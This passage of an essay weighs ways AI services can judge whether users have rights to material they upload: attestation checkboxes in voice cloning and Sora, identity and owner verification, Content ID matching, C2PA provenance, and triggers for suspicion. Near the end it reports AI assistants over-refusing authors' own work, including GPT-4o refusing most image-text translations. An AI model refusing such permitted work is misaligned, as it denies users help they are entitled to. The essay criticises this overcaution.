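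OpenAI doesn't explain its ban on asking, but there are good reasons for it. Someone who plans to build a bomb will lie, and an innocent person will feel accused. Both reasons also apply to ownership, but less strongly. Many people reuse a photograph without realising that they need permission, so asking about it can change what honest people do. This makes a ban on asking harder to justify for ownership than for bombs.

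### Ticking a box

An attestation is a statement the user has to make at the time of use, for instance by ticking a box saying that the person pictured consents. It's more prominent than a warranty in the terms of service, which most people accept once without reading.

The best evidence on attestations comes from voice cloning, in which software learns to imitate a person from a recording. The American consumer organisation Consumer Reports tested six products and concluded in *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* that four lacked basic protection against unauthorised cloning. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the testers used existing audio of one of their own employees. ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo asked them only to tick a box, or make a similar statement, confirming that they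 had the legal right to clone the voice.

The other two companies asked for more. Resemble AI wanted the speaker to record in real time, but NBC Miami reports that the testers got round this by playing a recording from a computer. Descript made the testers record a statement of consent in the voice they wanted to clone. NBC Miami calls this somewhat effective, because a cheat would need a clone from another service to read the statement. But four of the other five services would have supplied that clone to anyone who ticked a box, so the strength of Descript's check depended on its competitors' checks.

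Biometric Update's *Hi mom, it's me* reports that one of the four criticised companies said it already had other safeguards, including a voice CAPTCHA and a system that blocks the voices of hundreds of public figures. A block on famous voices can work without any statement from the user, but it does not protect the employee whose voice the testers cloned.

More than a year later, the Consumer Federation of America (2026) asked US regulators to investigate Speechify. Its complaint alleges that the company still relied on "little more than a self-attestation checkbox" and could produce a realistic voice clone from a few seconds of audio. No regulator had endorsed these allegations when the organisation published them. The organisation also notes that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, but that total covers all kinds of impersonation and doesn't show how much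 was lost to scams that used cloned voices.

A tick box produces almost no false refusals but lets in nearly every false claim, because anybody willing to tick it gets through. Stricter checks stop more false claims but also turn away more people with valid ones. For example, a man who has lost his voice to illness might want to rebuild it from old recordings. He has every right to do so, but he would fail a check that required him to read a statement of consent aloud.

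#### Sora's attestation for pictures of people

OpenAI tried both a ban and an attestation with Sora, its video generator. In October 2025 the version for developers rejected every input image that contained a human face, according to *Sora 2 Now Live* (2025), a note from the software company Flora to its customers. The ban stopped people from animating images of themselves as well as images of strangers.

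OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* (March 2026) describes a more permissive rule. Users could turn a photograph of family or friends into a video after attesting that they had consent from the people featured and the rights to upload the picture. The attestation was well designed because it covered both consent and copyright. OpenAI also set especially strict limits on what these videos could show, with even stricter ones for pictures of children, and watermarked every video that a user shared.

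OpenAI made a similar change to its DALL·E 2 policy in 2022, when it replaced a ban on faces with a promise from the user and filters on the results. We can't tell from either change how many users lied. Sora's website and app closed on 26 April 2026, about a month after OpenAI described the attestation. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* doesn't link the closure to uploaded faces.

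The wording of an attestation matters too. A student who may lawfully translate a chapter for private study can't truthfully tick "I own this". She could truthfully tick "I have the rights I need", but that requires a legal judgment she may not be able to make. Honest people who are unsure will give up, while everyone else will tick the box.

### Verifying the user or the owner

A provider could check users' identities, but knowing who somebody is doesn't show what they own. An identity check helps mainly when the material contains a name. If a novelist had proved her identity and her name matched the copyright notice on a chapter, an assistant would have good reason to believe that she wrote it. The check would fail if she used a pen name. It would also fail for a translator with a valid licence, because the notice would name someone else.

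Ownership is harder to verify than identity. Copyright doesn't depend on registration, so no register covers everything, and people rarely register everyday documents such as cover letters. Users would have to send contracts and emails as proof. The provider would then hold more confidential documents, many of them about the third parties that verification is meant to protect.

For likenesses, a better method is to let the person depicted decide. Sora's characters feature, originally called cameos, captured a user's own face and voice. That user chose who else could put the character in a video, could withdraw access at any time, and could see and delete every video that included it, even other people's drafts. An attestation about a friend's photograph gives the friend no such control, since the friend may never know the picture was uploaded.

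The drawback of verification is that the person depicted has to sign up first. A grandfather who died in 1960 can't sign up, so a service that required verification would turn away a family with an old photograph of him. Verification makes most sense for edits that an assistant would otherwise refuse to everyone, because it lets entitled users make them. Requiring it for proofreading would burden millions of people and prevent very little harm.

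### Matching uploads against known works

YouTube's Content ID compares uploaded videos with reference files from rights holders. A match automatically creates a claim, according to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*. Depending on the rights holder's settings, YouTube then blocks the video, runs advertisements on it or tracks how many people watch it, and the result can vary by country.

An uploader can dispute the claim. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that the claimant then has 30 days to release the claim, uphold it or request the video's removal, and that the claim expires if they don't reply. The claimant is therefore the first to judge whether the claim was right.

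Content ID processed a record 2.5 billion claims in 2025, and uploaders won most of their disputes, according to Van der Sar (2026) in *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*. In 2024, uploaders disputed 0.54% of automated claims and 1.13% of manual claims, and won over 65% of those disputes, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024*. Even at the lower rate, 2.2 billion claims would mean about 12 million disputes and nearly 8 million wins for uploaders.

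Wolters Kluwer's *YouTube Copyright Transparency Report*, a legal commentary on figures from the first half of 2021, treated 3.7 million disputes as evidence that over-blocking is real. That figure is not a count of wrongful blocks, because many disputes concerned advertising revenue on videos that stayed online. Also, when uploaders won, it was typically because the claimant released the claim or failed to reply, and a claimant can neglect to defend a valid claim.

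The 99% of claims that went undisputed were not necessarily correct. Some uploaders don't understand the process, some fear that a dispute will lead to a removal request, and many have too little money at stake to bother. The true error rate could be well above or somewhat below the roughly 0.4% of claims that uploaders overturned.

An AI provider that copied this system would face further problems:

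- **Coverage.** Only a little over 9,000 rights holders could use Content ID in 2021, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed Nearly 1.5 Billion Content ID Claims in 2021* (2022). Music In Africa's *YouTube pays $12b via Content ID, boosts music monetisation* later put the number at more than 7,700. A similar register for text would contain bestsellers and newspapers, and would miss the stranger's essay, the client list and the party photograph.
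- **Authority.** A match identifies the work but doesn't show whether the user has permission. The novelist's published chapter would match, as it would in CopyGuard's web search, while a stolen unpublished draft would not.
- **Remedies.** In 2024 rights holders chose to earn money from over 90% of Content ID claims, so they usually preferred a paid use to a blocked one. An assistant that refused after every match would block many uses that the owner might have accepted for a fee.
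- **Time.** Someone who needs a translation this afternoon can't wait 30 days for the claimant to answer.

Matching could still help with a narrow task, such as spotting a whole commercial novel that a user wants to turn into clean text. Even then, the assistant should respond to a match by asking about the user's rights, since the user may be the novel's author or publisher.

### Reading where a file came from

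The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a standard for attaching a signed history to a file. A camera or editing program records how it made the picture, and sometimes who was using it. It calculates a short code from the picture's contents and signs the record with a cryptographic key. Other software can repeat the calculation and check the signature. If someone changed the picture without updating the record, the codes won't match.

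OpenAI put C2PA metadata in all Sora videos. Many also carried a moving watermark with the creator's name, and OpenAI kept internal search tools that could trace a video back to Sora even without the metadata. A provider with such tools might recognise a file its own service made, and in some cases tell whether the user who submitted it had also made it.

Provenance metadata would reveal much less about most material. A screenshot doesn't keep the original's metadata, older photographs never had any, and pasted text normally has none. An assistant that treated missing metadata as suspicious would therefore suspect nearly every user. OpenAI and Anthropic don't pass image metadata to their models, so a separate program would have to read it. A signed record that names a photographer is useful evidence of who took the picture, but it won't show whether she has since sold the copyright or given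 the user a licence.

### Giving less, or saying what was assumed

An assistant can also do a smaller version of the task. If a student wants a whole essay paraphrased, it could mark the unclear sentences and explain how to fix them. These comments would help a student who wrote the essay without doing the rewriting for one who copied it. An honest user loses little if the smaller version is what they need. The approach fails when the user needs the full result, as the novelist does when she wants a French translation for a publisher.

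The gentlest alternative is to complete the task and state the assumption. After translating the short story, the assistant could add, "I've assumed you have the author's permission to publish this. If you don't, you'll probably need it." The user doesn't have to reply, and OpenAI's rule against screening questions doesn't apply because the assistant hasn't asked one. The reminder could help a careless user, though a dishonest one will ignore it.

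With the earlier figures for the story, a reminder that stopped only 5% of unauthorised publications would prevent 0.05 units of harm. If the burden of reading it were 0.005 units, the reminder would be worthwhile, though asking the question would still be better. For the proofread essay, the same reminder would prevent only about 0.001 units of harm, which is less than the burden of reading it. Assistants should therefore save these reminders for requests where permission really matters, especially because people soon stop reading a warning that appears every time.

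### Signals that should end the presumption

Whichever default a developer chooses, evidence should override it when that evidence makes it unreasonable to go ahead with the particular task without a further check. The evidence doesn't have to prove that the user lacks authority.

| Signal | Should it end the presumption? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The user says the owner refused permission | Yes | People rarely invent this |
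| A document marked confidential, which the user wants to publish | Yes | The marking contradicts the request |
| A named author, and a request to remove the name | Usually | The edit hides who made the work |
| A copyright notice | Not alone | Authors and licensees have such copies too |
| Polished prose or a professional-looking photograph | Not alone | It shows skill, not ownership |

An admission of wrongdoing is the strongest signal, and the assistant should normally decline if its help would add to the harm. It should still consider what the user has actually admitted. "I didn't write this" is not an admission of wrongdoing, since editors and translators often say it, whereas "She told me not to share this" suggests that the user is acting against someone's wishes.

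How much a confidentiality marking matters depends more on the task. A manager who wants a private summary of her own firm's confidential report is doing ordinary work, assuming the firm allows use of the assistant. If she wants the report turned into a blog post, the assistant should ask whether the firm has approved its release. Confidentiality markings also appear on users' own drafts, such as the "Do not distribute" footer on papers submitted to ICML.

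Removing an author's name can also be innocent. A teacher may want pupils' names taken off their essays before a colleague marks them, and a researcher may be preparing her own paper for anonymous review. The request becomes much more suspicious if the user wants another name put in. If the user asks only for the removal, the assistant should ask what the new version is for, even though OpenAI's rule would probably forbid the question if the assistant might refuse because of the answer. A request to remove a picture agency's watermark needs a better explanation than a request to remove a name.

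A copyright notice is not enough on its own, but it can strengthen other evidence, such as the user's earlier statement that the named author is a competitor.

The quality of a work is an even worse guide to whether the user has rights to it. A photo shop that refused to print professional-looking pictures without a signed release from the photographer would turn away a gifted amateur and a bride whose photographer had died, but it would print a blurry snapshot stolen from somebody's phone. An assistant that doubted users because their prose was good would make the same mistake, and would insult the users who write best.

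AI assistants sometimes refuse to help authors with their own work, but nobody appears to have published a count of the people affected, and the evidence is indirect. GPT-4o refused most requests to translate pictures of text when nothing showed who the user was, so it would probably have refused the text's author too. YouTube's dispute figures suggest that automated copyright systems also obstruct some entitled uploaders, though the figures don't show how many. YouTube gives uploaders a complaint form, whereas a chatbot user who is refused may just reword the request or go elsewhere.

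Providers could use their own records to estimate how often assistants refuse to work on users' own material. They could search for conversations in which the assistant declined for copyright reasons and the user replied with something like "but I wrote this", then ask a sample of those users for evidence. The count would be rough, because some users would be lying and many authors would have left without replying, but it would help developers estimate how much harm these refusals do, which they now have to guess.
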